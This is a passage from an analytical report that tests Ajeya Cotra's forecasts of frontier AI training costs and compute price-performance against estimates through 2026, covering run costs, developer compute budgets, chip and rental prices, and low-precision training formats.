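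The hourly price may be too low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024. That is around 2 billion H100-hours over the year. OpenAI's compute bill for 2024 was about $7 billion, so it paid more than $3 per H100-hour on average. At that price GPT-4.5 would have cost about $600 million, a little above Cotra's projection for its date. But the bill also covers older, less efficient chips, so the average probably overstates what OpenAI paid for H100s.

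Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It got the same cost from rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour as from depreciation and energy. The gap between the two methods, which Cottier and colleagues found to be twofold, therefore depends on how much cloud companies charge above their own costs and how quickly an analyst assumes that chips lose value. Both calculations use the same chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred largely from vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement doesn't make the estimate reliable.

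The costs of the 2026 runs have to be calculated from estimates of their hardware or compute. In the forum estimate, 200,000 H100s run for three months, or about 440 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $880 million. Epoch AI's price range of $1.50 to $3 gives $660 million to $1.3 billion.

The only input available for estimating GPT-6 Astra's cost is the New York Times figure of about 9e26 FLOP. On H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak and costing $2 an hour each, the run would have cost about $1.3 billion. If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the peak doubles and the cost falls to about $630 million. OpenAI may also have used newer chips that deliver more computation per dollar, which would lower both estimates.

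In the table, asterisks again mark assumed completion dates, and the gap ratios are for spending.

| Run | Completed | Rental cost, dollars of the time | Rental cost, 2020 dollars | Projected spending, 2020 dollars | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | $80 million | $68 million | $120 million | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | September 2024 | $390 million | $320 million | $450 million | 0.7 |
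| Grok 4 | May 2025* | $490 million | $390 million | $660 million | 0.6 |
| Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 (forum estimate) | March 2026* | $880 million | $690 million | $1.1 billion | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Times figure) | July 2026* | $630 million–$1.3 billion | $490–990 million | $1.2 billion | 0.4–0.8 |

The ratios are less reliable than their similarity suggests. Four of the five costs assume a price close to $2 per H100-hour, so an error in that price would skew all four in the same direction. Cottier and colleagues consider their amortized estimates for models trained on GPUs accurate only to within a factor of three or four, and the GPT-4 cost in the table is double one of those estimates. The table also uses the later of the two possible dates for Cotra's $1 billion. If she meant the beginning of 2025, every ratio falls, and Grok 4's falls to about a third.

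### How fast the cost has grown

From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the cost of the largest training run to date rose by a factor of about 1.9 a year after inflation. Cotra's projected spending grows at almost exactly the same rate between 2021 and 2025. By these estimates, actual spending started below her projection and stayed below it by about the same proportion.

Trends fitted to many models are steeper. Cottier and colleagues found that amortized cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Rental cost grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, so the choice of method affects the estimated level of spending much more than the trend. Leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs raised the growth in amortized cost to a factor of about 3 a year. Google doesn't sell these chips, so the researchers had to estimate what Google spent on each one, which they put at about $5,000.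 That estimate is why they put the cost of Gemini 1.0 Ultra at $30 million, less than GPT-4, although Gemini used more than twice the compute.

Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives a newer figure for cost growth of 3.5 times a year. Extending Grok 4's $490 million cost at that rate gives $1.4 billion for March 2026 and $2.1 billion for July 2026, or $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion in 2020 dollars. Spending would then have caught up with Cotra's projection in the spring and passed it by the summer. The estimates from hardware and compute are lower and probably the better guide to individual runs, because the cost of the record run has grown more slowly than the broader trend since GPT-4. But they rely on little evidence about the 2026 models, and a single larger, undisclosed run could put the record back on the trend.

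Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's amortized cost estimates, adjusted for inflation, up to July 2026. The most expensive run on the chart cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. With GPT-4 at $40 million, that is about $400 million, which is close to the estimate for Grok 4. The chart covers only the models for which Epoch AI has published a cost, so it gives only a minimum for the cost of the most expensive run as of 2026.

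### The forecasts of $80 million and $1 billion

Cotra thought an $80 million training run was quite likely by the end of 2021, but no known run came close by then. Google's Minerva, released in 2022, would have cost $15 million at the price-performance she projected for 2021. GPT-4 finished training eight months after the end of 2021 and cost about $68 million in 2020 dollars. Her forecast included unreleased runs, but a run that met it would have cost about five times as much as Minerva.

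The forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was closer, but still too high by a factor of about 2.5. Grok 4, the most expensive run of that year with a published estimate, cost about $390 million in 2020 dollars. If costs grew from there by 3.5 times a year, they would reach $1 billion in early 2026. At 1.9 times a year, they would reach it late in 2026, so the billion-dollar run would be less than a year late in either case. Cotra's conservative value of $300 million was a little too low.

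Some evidence suggests that insiders expected more spending than these estimates show. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that developers were likely to spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. Cottier and colleagues took him to mean amortized cost, which would make the rental cost even higher. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is well below Amodei's figure, but a developer might have trained a more expensive model without releasing it, or Amodei may have been counting more than the final run.

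The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were much further off. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and GPT-4.5 cost about eleven times that in nominal dollars. Cotra's interpolated path gives $530 million in 2020 dollars for the same date, about 1.7 times the actual cost. The superforecasters made their forecasts two years after Cotra, when the end of 2024 was much closer. They also expected slow growth after 2024, with spending doubling every 8.4 years.

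The forecasters' written reasons, which Hadshar collects, show what went wrong. Several noted that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for some years. One team pointed out that the growth OpenAI described in 2018 would have required a run costing $200 million to $1.5 billion in 2021, while GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. Both were fair criticisms of the trend behind Cotra's early figures, and they correctly implied that her forecast for 2021 was too high. Others cited cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or a shortage of training text. One argued that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

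OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before the tournament's superforecasters submitted their final forecasts that October. The run used roughly 35 times as much compute as DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. At rental prices, it cost twice the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024, and its amortized cost was about equal to that median. They couldn't have known this, because OpenAI didn't announce GPT-4 until the following March. But the tournament's question, like Cotra's forecast, counted unreleased models, and Hadshar found no sign that the forecasters had allowed for them.

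### Where the rest of the compute money went

Cotra's spending forecast wasn't too low, even though company budgets for compute have grown far beyond $1 billion. OpenAI's bill for 2024 shows why. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference, meaning running models for customers. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute in 2024, as part of a charge spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that the charge covered two years, which makes the full research bill $2 billion. The total is then $6.8 billion, of which $5 billion went to research and development. These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter.

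GPT-4.5's final run cost about $390 million, which was less than 6% of OpenAI's total compute bill and about 8% of its research and development compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of all the models OpenAI released from that year's work made up 9.6% of its research and development compute. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

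The final run probably accounts for a larger share of the actual computation than of the money. Denain and Wu point out that experiments waste more chip time than a final run does, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer useful operations.

OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose to a projected $9 billion in 2025, Epoch AI reports, but GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI was also serving many more customers, and Epoch AI estimates that inference took about half of its compute in 2025, a larger share than the year before. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its total compute budget for 2025. Even if GPT-6 Astra's final run cost $1.3 billion, it would account for less than 3% of the 2026 commitment.

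Anthropic's budget has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023, about as much as one run like GPT-4.5, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, cites the exact figure from Anthropic's securities filing as $9.863 billion for compute and infrastructure. Over the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic spent $18.8 billion, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. It spent more in the third quarter than in the first two combined, which came to $8.945 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

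Much of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter paid for serving customers, who brought in $17 billion in revenue. Some of it also reflects higher prices. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company bought compute under short-term contracts that cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. Sacra estimates that this short-term compute cost $5 billion, about half the quarter's total. An $880 million run, the forum estimate for Claude Mythos, would have been about 9% of that total.

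### Testing the ratio of project cost to final run

The evidence for individual models up to GPT-4 fits Cotra's assumption that a whole project costs two to ten times as much as the compute for its final run. Cottier and colleagues estimated from a few disclosures that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. In those disclosures, smaller versions of GPT-3 accounted for at least 14% of that project's compute, smaller models took about 63% of BLOOM's, and the OPT-175B team put its total cost at roughly twice that of its largest run. With staff included, GPT-4's development cost about 3.5 to 5 times as much as its final run on an amortized basis.

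Recent company accounts give higher ratios. Denain and Wu compared research and development compute with final runs at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | R&D compute ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
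| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

OpenAI's ratio is slightly above the top of Cotra's range even before adding salaries and data. The Chinese companies' ratios are within the range when only compute is counted. A company that follows others can skip some of the experiments they ran to find out what works, which may explain MiniMax's lower ratio, but Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to establish this. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. Without its video models, the share spent on final runs falls to about 12%.

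These ratios are only a rough test, because Cotra was describing a single project and the accounts cover all of a company's research. OpenAI's $5 billion includes work on several models and research that may not produce results for years. A ratio for GPT-4.5 alone would be lower, though nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

The company totals suggest that Cotra was roughly right about how much a leading developer would spend on building new models by 2025, but that OpenAI put a smaller share of it into any single final run than she expected. Her forecast of a $1 billion final run in 2025, with her assumption that a whole project costs two to ten times as much as its final run, implies a project cost of $2 billion to $10 billion. OpenAI's projected $9 billion of research and development compute for 2025 is about $7 billion in 2020 dollars, which is within that range.

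## How much more computation did a dollar of chips buy than projected?

A dollar of chip rental bought about twice as much computation in 2024 and 2025 as Cotra projected, even without any improvement in number format or utilization. By the middle of 2026 most of that advantage had gone, because rental prices had risen by about half. Companies that design their own chips got much more computation per dollar than companies that rent Nvidia's.

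To isolate price, the calculations below assume 16-bit arithmetic at a third of the chip's peak speed, as Cotra did in 2020, unless otherwise noted. Gains from better utilization or 8-bit training would be additional.

### From the V100 to Blackwell

Nvidia's Blackwell chips began shipping in volume in late 2024. The GB200, one of the main Blackwell products, costs nearly four times as much per chip as the V100 did and is twenty times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic.

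| Chip | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Price of one chip | Peak FLOP/s per dollar of chip price |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1.25e14 | about $10,000 (2018) | 1.3e10 |
| A100 | 3.1e14 | $12,000 (2022) | 2.6e10 |
| H100 | 9.9e14 | $30,000 (2023), $28,000 (2024), $26,000 (2025) | 3.3e10 to 3.8e10 |
| GB200 | 2.5e15 | about $37,000 (2025) | 6.8e10 |
| Google TPU v6e | 9.2e14 | about $4,100 (2025, cost to Google) | 2.2e11 |

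The A100 price comes from Epoch AI's chip sales data, and the H100 prices from Epoch AI's 2026 study of what buyers got for their money. The V100 price is a rough figure for the time. The GB200 and TPU prices follow from ratios in the 2026 study. For example, a GB200 has about 2.5 times the 16-bit speed of an H100 and offers 1.76 times the performance per dollar of an H100 bought for $26,000:

$26,000 × 2.5 ÷ 1.76 ≈ $37,000

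From the V100 in 2018 to the GB200 in 2025, speed per dollar rose 5.4-fold, or almost sevenfold after inflation. Cotra's rate of 1.32 times a year also compounds to a factor of seven over seven years. The V100 price is too uncertain to support so close a match, but the comparison suggests that Cotra's long-run rate was about right for Nvidia's chips.

Even so, the projection for 2025 was too low. Cotra dated the V100's price-performance to 2020, when Nvidia was about to replace the chip. Dating it two years earlier, with growth of 32% a year, would have raised the projection by a factor of 1.7. Cotra also projected growth of only 22% a year between 2020 and 2025, which lowered the 2025 figure by another factor of 1.5. If rents had tracked chip prices, the V100's $1 rent would imply a 2025 figure about 2.6 times higher than the projection.

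### What renters paid

Rents didn't track chip prices that closely. The next table converts hourly rents into FLOP per 2020 dollar and compares the results with Cotra's projection. The cost estimates for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 use the A100 rent and the 2024 and 2025 H100 rents.

| Chip and date | Rent per chip-hour | FLOP per 2020 dollar | Projected | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 2020 | $1.00 | 1.5e17 | 1.5e17 | 1.0 |
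| A100, August 2022 | $1.40 | 3.2e17 | 2.1e17 | 1.5 |
| H100, September 2024 | $2.12 | 6.8e17 | 3.1e17 | 2.2 |
| TPU v6e, late 2024 (list price) | $2.70 | 4.9e17 | 3.3e17 | 1.5 |
| H100, May 2025 | $2.05 | 7.2e17 | 3.6e17 | 2.0 |
| H100, May 2026 | $2.94 | 5.2e17 | 4.5e17 | 1.2 |
| GB200, mid-2026 (list price) | $10.50 | 3.7e17 | 4.5e17 | 0.8 |

The V100's ratio is 1.0 because Cotra's path starts from that chip at that rent. If the $1 billion year in Cotra's model means the beginning of 2025 rather than the end, the ratio for May 2025 falls from 2.0 to 1.6.

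Up to May 2025, a renter's FLOP per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, somewhat faster than Cotra's 1.32. Over the whole period to May 2026, it grew by a factor of only about 1.26 a year, because demand had outrun supply and not because the hardware had got worse. Digital Citizen puts the H100's rent at just under $2 an hour in January 2026. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* reports that a price index run by the data firm Ornn reached a record $2.94 on 25 May, then fell by 3% to 9%.

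Rental prices for Blackwell chips moved even more. Tunguz reports that Ornn's index for the B200, a Blackwell chip slightly slower than the GB200, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. A renter got about 1.5e18 FLOP per 2020 dollar at the lower price, 3.6 times the projection, and 7.0e17 at the higher price, 1.6 times the projection. For a buyer on the spot market, this six-week change was larger than two years of the progress Cotra forecast. Tunguz notes that the jumps coincided with the release of major models. Other sources show a smaller rise, with Digital Citizen giving a B200 rent of just under $5 an hour as early as January.

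Where a customer rents matters even more. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100 prices ranging from $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces to $12.29 on demand from the largest cloud companies. The cheapest offer gave more than twice the projected FLOP per dollar, and the most expensive gave about a quarter of it. Nobody would rent tens of thousands of chips for three months at either price, but an analyst who chose an H100 price carelessly could reach almost any conclusion about the forecast.

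### Epoch AI's study of chips sold from 2023 to 2025

The few chips above leave out most of the market. Epoch AI covered more of it by combining sales and price data for 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total computing performance of the chips sold by the total spent on them in constant 2025 dollars, which gives more weight to the chips that buyers spent more on.

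Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year on this measure, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which is entirely above Cotra's 32%. But from 2023 to mid-2024 it grew by only 6% a year, because most of the money went to the H100, whose price fell only slightly, according to Epoch AI. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as spending moved to Blackwell chips. By the last quarter of 2025, the GB200 and its successor, the GB300, accounted for almost four fifths of the $60 billion that buyers spent.

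Part of the flat stretch came from the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with US limits on exports to China, rather than from the chips American developers were buying. The H20 offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and made up around a tenth of spending in each quarter from mid-2024 to early 2025. Removing it raises the average for those quarters by 8% or 9%.

The unit of performance is also unusual. Epoch AI counts bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 9.9e14 operations a second at 16 bits and twice as many at 8 bits, and both come to the same total:

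9.9e14 × 16 = 1.98e15 × 8 ≈ 1.6e16 bit-operations per second

The study therefore doesn't count a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training as a gain, which makes it a good test of price alone, except for the GB300. Epoch AI uses each chip's highest bit-operation total across the formats it supports, and Nvidia gave the GB300 extra speed only in 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300 therefore has 50% more bit-operations than the GB200, although it is no faster at 16 bits.

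Epoch AI's quarterly table is detailed enough to correct for this. Cutting the GB300's performance by a third and refitting the trend lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year. The same fit without the correction reproduces Epoch AI's 49%. On a 16-bit basis, price-performance probably grew faster than Cotra's 32%, but the difference is too small to be sure of, given so few quarters and such uneven growth.

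The gains also took time to reach the largest runs. The study counts chips when their makers sell them, but developers have to install them before training can begin. The estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 both assume H100s, so neither run benefited from the Blackwell gain.

### Older estimates of slower growth

An earlier study by Epoch AI found a lower rate. It covered 470 models of graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that Nvidia makes, released between 2006 and 2021. Their FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew 33% a year. Epoch AI noted that this doubling time was close to Cotra's 2.5 years.

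| Chips in the earlier study | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs, 32-bit | 2.46 years | 33% |
| 91 GPUs with 16-bit data | 2.30 years | 35% |
| 26 GPUs common in AI research | 2.07 years | 40% |
| 57 best GPUs of their month | 2.95 years | 26% |

Epoch AI concluded at the time that a doubling time below two years was implausible. Its newer estimate is 1.7 years, but the 16-bit correction raises that to about two years, almost exactly the earlier figure for GPUs used in AI research.

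The two studies also measure different things. The earlier one tracks chips by release date and gives every GPU equal weight, including gaming cards that no AI developer would use. The newer one tracks purchases, so it rises when buyers switch from an old chip to a better one that has been on sale for months, even though no chip has improved. Epoch AI suspected a similar effect in its earlier data, and thought that researchers' growing willingness to pay for better GPUs explained some of the faster trend among AI chips. A measure based on purchases is more relevant for forecasting how much compute the largest run's budget can buy, but three years of data with only one change of chip generation are a poor guide to the long-run rate.

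Estimates from before 2020 ranged much more widely. Epoch AI lists a 2019 analysis that found a doubling time of 4.4 years at 32 bits and 1.8 years for one kind of 16-bit operation, though the 1.8-year figure came from nine data points. Cotra's 2.5 years was well inside the range of published estimates, but some readers thought it too optimistic. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argued that prices would not keep halving every 2.5 years for the next fifty years. Progress up to 2025 does not support that objection, but it was mainly about the decades afterwards.

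### Nvidia's margin and chips at cost

Much of what a buyer pays for an Nvidia chip is profit. Live in the Future cites Epoch AI's estimate that a B200 costs $5,700 to $7,300 to make and typically sells for about $35,000. gentic.news gives the central estimate as $6,400, for a gross margin of 82%. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia earns a lower margin on the larger systems in which it sells most Blackwell chips.

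Google and Amazon don't pay this margin on the chips they design themselves. Google pays the manufacturing cost plus the profit of its partner Broadcom, and Epoch AI estimates both to get a price per chip. That is why Google's TPU v6e appears to offer more than three times the 16-bit speed per dollar of a GB200. For the same reason, Amazon's Trainium2 has about 2.5 times the GB200's bit-operations per dollar.

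Google's advantage comes almost entirely from not paying a markup like Nvidia's. If Google sold the TPU v6e at the markup Nvidia charges on a B200, the chip would cost about $22,000 and provide 4.1e10 FLOP/s per dollar, slightly more than an H100 and well below a GB200. Outside customers get little of the benefit. At Google's list price of $2.70 an hour, the TPU v6e offered less computation per dollar than a rented H100 did in late 2024.

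Cotra didn't specify in the forecast which kind of buyer would carry out the largest run. The rental figures suit OpenAI, but they understate price-performance for Google by an unknown amount, probably a factor of two or more on the chips themselves.

The advantage is smaller for the whole computer than for the chip alone. GPT-4's hardware cost about $32,000 per A100 with servers and networking, while the bare chip cost about $12,000. Removing an 82% margin from the chip's price would have cut the total by less than a third. Chip price trends, including Epoch AI's 49%, are therefore a poor guide to the cost of servers and networking, which make up more than half of the hardware cost, and they exclude buildings and electricity.

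### Contract prices in 2026

The largest developers rarely disclose what they pay for compute, but stock-market filings in 2026 revealed some prices. In May, SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI and its Colossus data centres, disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) took its headline figure from those terms. A later version of the filing, quoted in Robonomics' *SpaceX*, an investor's newsletter, added that the deal covered about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs:

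$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $5.27 per GPU-hour

That average covers very different chips. Robonomics assumes that Anthropic got all of the first Colossus site, with 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) and 30,000 Blackwell GB200s. That would leave about 95,000 Blackwell GPUs at the second site. If the 200,000 older chips each cost the May market rate of $2.94 an hour, the Blackwell chips each cost about $9 an hour. Robonomics found list prices of $9 to $11 for the GB200, so Anthropic seems to have paid roughly list price despite the size of its order.

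With this mix of chips, the clusters have a combined 16-bit peak of about 5.1e20 FLOP/s. Running at a third of that peak, they could perform 4.5e26 FLOP a month, nearly as much as Grok 4's entire training run. Anthropic would get about 3.6e17 FLOP per dollar, or 4.6e17 per 2020 dollar. Cotra projected 4.5e17 for that month.

SpaceX's next contract, with Google, was more expensive. Google agreed in June to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for about 110,000 GPUs, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. If the chips are mostly GB200s and GB300s, as Robonomics believes, Google gets around two thirds of the projected FLOP per dollar. Google's own chips provide some of the cheapest AI computation in the world, so it presumably agreed to pay top prices for Nvidia's because it couldn't get enough of its own in time.

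These contracts are imperfect evidence of training costs. The prices include processors, storage and networking, and The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic wanted the capacity mainly for serving customers. The contracts are also unusually short for their size, and short contracts cost more. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily find other customers "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity", as quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic later bought more capacity, and its October filing put the SpaceX bill at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, but because the order is larger, the new rate can't be used to infer a price per chip.

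A developer that signed a three-year contract in 2024 or 2025 would be paying much less than these prices. But the contracts show that the largest buyers can't count on a discount during a shortage.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra raised the 2025 figure for price-performance from 4e17 to 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar. Hadshar quotes three reasons:

- The V100 was a better guide to 2018 or 2019 than to 2020, and the A100 did two to three times as much per dollar.
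- Large companies paid a half to a third of the $1 an hour that Cotra had assumed.
- Utilization had improved from about a third to perhaps a half.

With the middle of each range, the correction comes to a factor of 9.4:

4e17 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.8e18

The low and high ends of the ranges give 2.4e18 and 5.4e18. Cotra left the 2.5-year halving time unchanged, so the revision raised the whole path without making it steeper.

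The correction for the newer chip was the most accurate. An A100 has 2.5 times the V100's 16-bit speed, and at $1.40 an hour it delivered about 2.1 times as much computation per dollar, adjusted for inflation, which is at the low end of Cotra's range.

The large-buyer discount lasted only for a while. For GPT-4, owning the chips cost about half as much as renting them, but for Grok 4 it cost the same. OpenAI's average price in 2024 and the SpaceX contracts show no discount either. Large customers do pay far less than the biggest cloud companies' on-demand list prices, but Cotra's $1 for a V100 was already low before any discount.

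Utilization also rose, though perhaps not to 50%. Meta reported about 40% for Llama 3.1, which would increase computation per dollar by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.5 at 50% utilization.

Multiplying the factors that lasted, 2.1 and 1.2, gives a correction of about 2.5 and a 2025 value of 1.0e18 FLOP per 2020 dollar. The H100's rental price in May 2025 gives a similar value, 8.6e17 at 40% utilization. By this measure, the original forecast was too low by a factor of about two, and the revised forecast was too high by a factor of more than four. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could double the actual figure, and the revised forecast would then be closer.

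Hadshar came to a different conclusion in 2023. Using an Epoch AI estimate of price-performance at the time, she found that Cotra's 3.8e18 was already inaccurate but was certain to be closer than the superforecasters' median of 7e17 for 2024. Based on rental prices, the superforecasters were closer, since an H100 delivered 6.8e17 in September 2024. This was partly luck, because their question asked about the retail price of a processor, and one team complained that five of its eight forecasters had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and so predicted worse prices than those already available.

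The choice between purchase and rental prices can account for a gap of this size. If a company buys a GB200 for $37,000 and runs it for three years at half its 16-bit peak, it gets about 4.0e18 FLOP per 2020 dollar. That is almost exactly Cotra's revised figure, but it leaves out the cost of the server, network, building and electricity. An H100 bought for $26,000 would reach 2.3e18 on the same terms. Google's TPU v6e, at cost, would reach 1.3e19, enough to beat the revised forecast even with those other costs included.

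## How much came from number formats and utilization?

Number formats and utilization together probably raised computation per dollar in the 2025 and 2026 runs to about 1.4 times what Cotra projected, in addition to the gain from cheaper chips. The plausible range is wide, from 0.8 to 2.2 times, because the developers of the largest models publish almost nothing about either factor.

### Why fewer bits are faster

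A floating-point number works like scientific notation. Some of its bits hold the exponent, which sets how large or small the number can be, and others hold the significant digits. The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits, so a chip can fit many more multipliers if the numbers are shorter. Shorter numbers also use less memory and take less time to move.

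On Nvidia's recent chips, halving the bits used for each number doubles peak speed. The earlier step from 32 bits to 16 brought a larger gain because it also moved the work onto tensor cores. Blackwell was Nvidia's first chip generation with hardware for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic.

The cost is precision, and training becomes unstable without countermeasures:

| Format | Possible values | What training needs to stay stable |
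|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 4.3 billion | Nothing special |
| 16-bit (FP16, BF16) | 65,536 | A 32-bit master copy of the parameters and 32-bit running totals; FP16 also needs rescaling so that very small values don't round to zero |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 256 | The same, plus scaling factors for groups of numbers and higher precision in sensitive parts of the model |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 16 | The same, plus smaller groups, partly random rounding, a transformation that spreads out extreme values, and higher precision in the last layers |

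BF16 has mostly replaced FP16 because it has as many exponent bits as a 32-bit number and so covers the same range. No 8-bit format can cover that range and still keep enough digits, so developers multiply each group of numbers by a scaling factor that makes the largest one fit. A single extreme value can then push the rest of its group towards zero, but with smaller groups it affects fewer numbers.

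### DeepSeek-V3 as a documented case

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 8 bits that year. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no earlier large open model had used 8-bit training.

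Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying large matrices. Each layer needs one such multiplication to process the text and two more to work out how to adjust the parameters, and DeepSeek did all three in 8 bits. It kept 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic for these parts:

- the input and output stages, which convert tokens to numbers and back
- the attention operation, which relates each token to earlier ones
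- the step that chooses which parameters a token will use
- the normalization steps, which keep values in a steady range

DeepSeek also kept the master copy of the parameters in 32 bits.

The H800 chips caused a further problem because they keep only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products of 8-bit numbers. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, DeepSeek found errors of nearly 2%. It got around this by moving the partial sums to ordinary 32-bit circuits after every 128 products.

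To check the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, in both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic on about a trillion tokens each. The loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text, differed by less than 0.25% between the two formats, which DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training. The evidence for the full model, DeepSeek-V3, is less direct because DeepSeek did not report a 16-bit version of it, and it is almost three times as large as the bigger test model and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

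Training in 8 bits should in theory have doubled the speed of the matrix multiplications, but the measures that compensate for the lower precision take time. *Low precision training*, a set of engineering notes, describes a presentation in which DeepSeek's recipe gave the smallest speedup of the 8-bit methods compared on the H100, because the chip had to apply the scaling factors in the middle of each multiplication. Blackwell chips do the scaling in hardware, and the notes suggest a speedup of 50% to 60% over 16-bit training is possible.

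Nvidia's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports a smaller measured gain for models with 8 billion parameters trained on B200 chips. The last column below shows the measured speed divided by the B200's peak in each format, which is 2.25e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, 4.5e15 at 8 bits and 9e15 at 4 bits.

| Format | Measured FLOP/s per chip | Speedup over 16-bit | Share of that format's peak |
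|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.17e15 | – | 52% |
| 8-bit | 1.55e15 | 1.33× | 34% |
| 4-bit | 1.85e15 | 1.59× | 21% |

Quadrupling peak throughput thus made training only 1.6 times as fast. Some of the work is still done in 16 bits, and the chip spends a growing share of its time scaling and moving data.

8-bit training may also be worse than it looks. A version of *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) revised after DeepSeek-V3 appeared argues that DeepSeek would not have needed such an unusual method if earlier 8-bit methods had been stable enough to save money. It also warns that developers may tune new 8-bit methods to familiar models and tasks, so that the methods seem equivalent to 16-bit training there but may not be in general.

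### Who trains in 8 or 4 bits

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that FP16 and BF16 each reached half of new models by about their third year. If 8-bit training follows that pattern, it would become standard around 2028. The largest models may switch sooner, since the early models in a new format tended to be among the most compute-intensive of their year. Epoch AI searched technical reports and published code for 837 notable models, but could identify the formats of only 272.

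Adoption seems to have been faster than that. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), which Nvidia revised in March 2026, describes 8-bit training as "now widely adopted". Nvidia profits when new formats lead customers to buy new chips, but other developers also report using 8-bit numbers. Meta announced in April 2025 that it was training Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters, in 8 bits on 32,000 GPUs. DeepSeek's next major model still uses 8-bit numbers, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes doing one part of the attention calculation in 4 bits.

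The best evidence for 4-bit training comes from Nvidia's own models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 55 billion active parameters that Nvidia pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. That is about 6.6e24 FLOP, less than a seventieth of the estimate for Grok 4. To measure the effect of the format, Nvidia copied the model at three points in training and continued training each copy in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than theirs on average. The copies are only a stand-in for a complete 16-bit run, because they had already done much of their training in 4 bits. At one point the model's loss rose when it should have fallen, and switching to 16 bits did not fix it.

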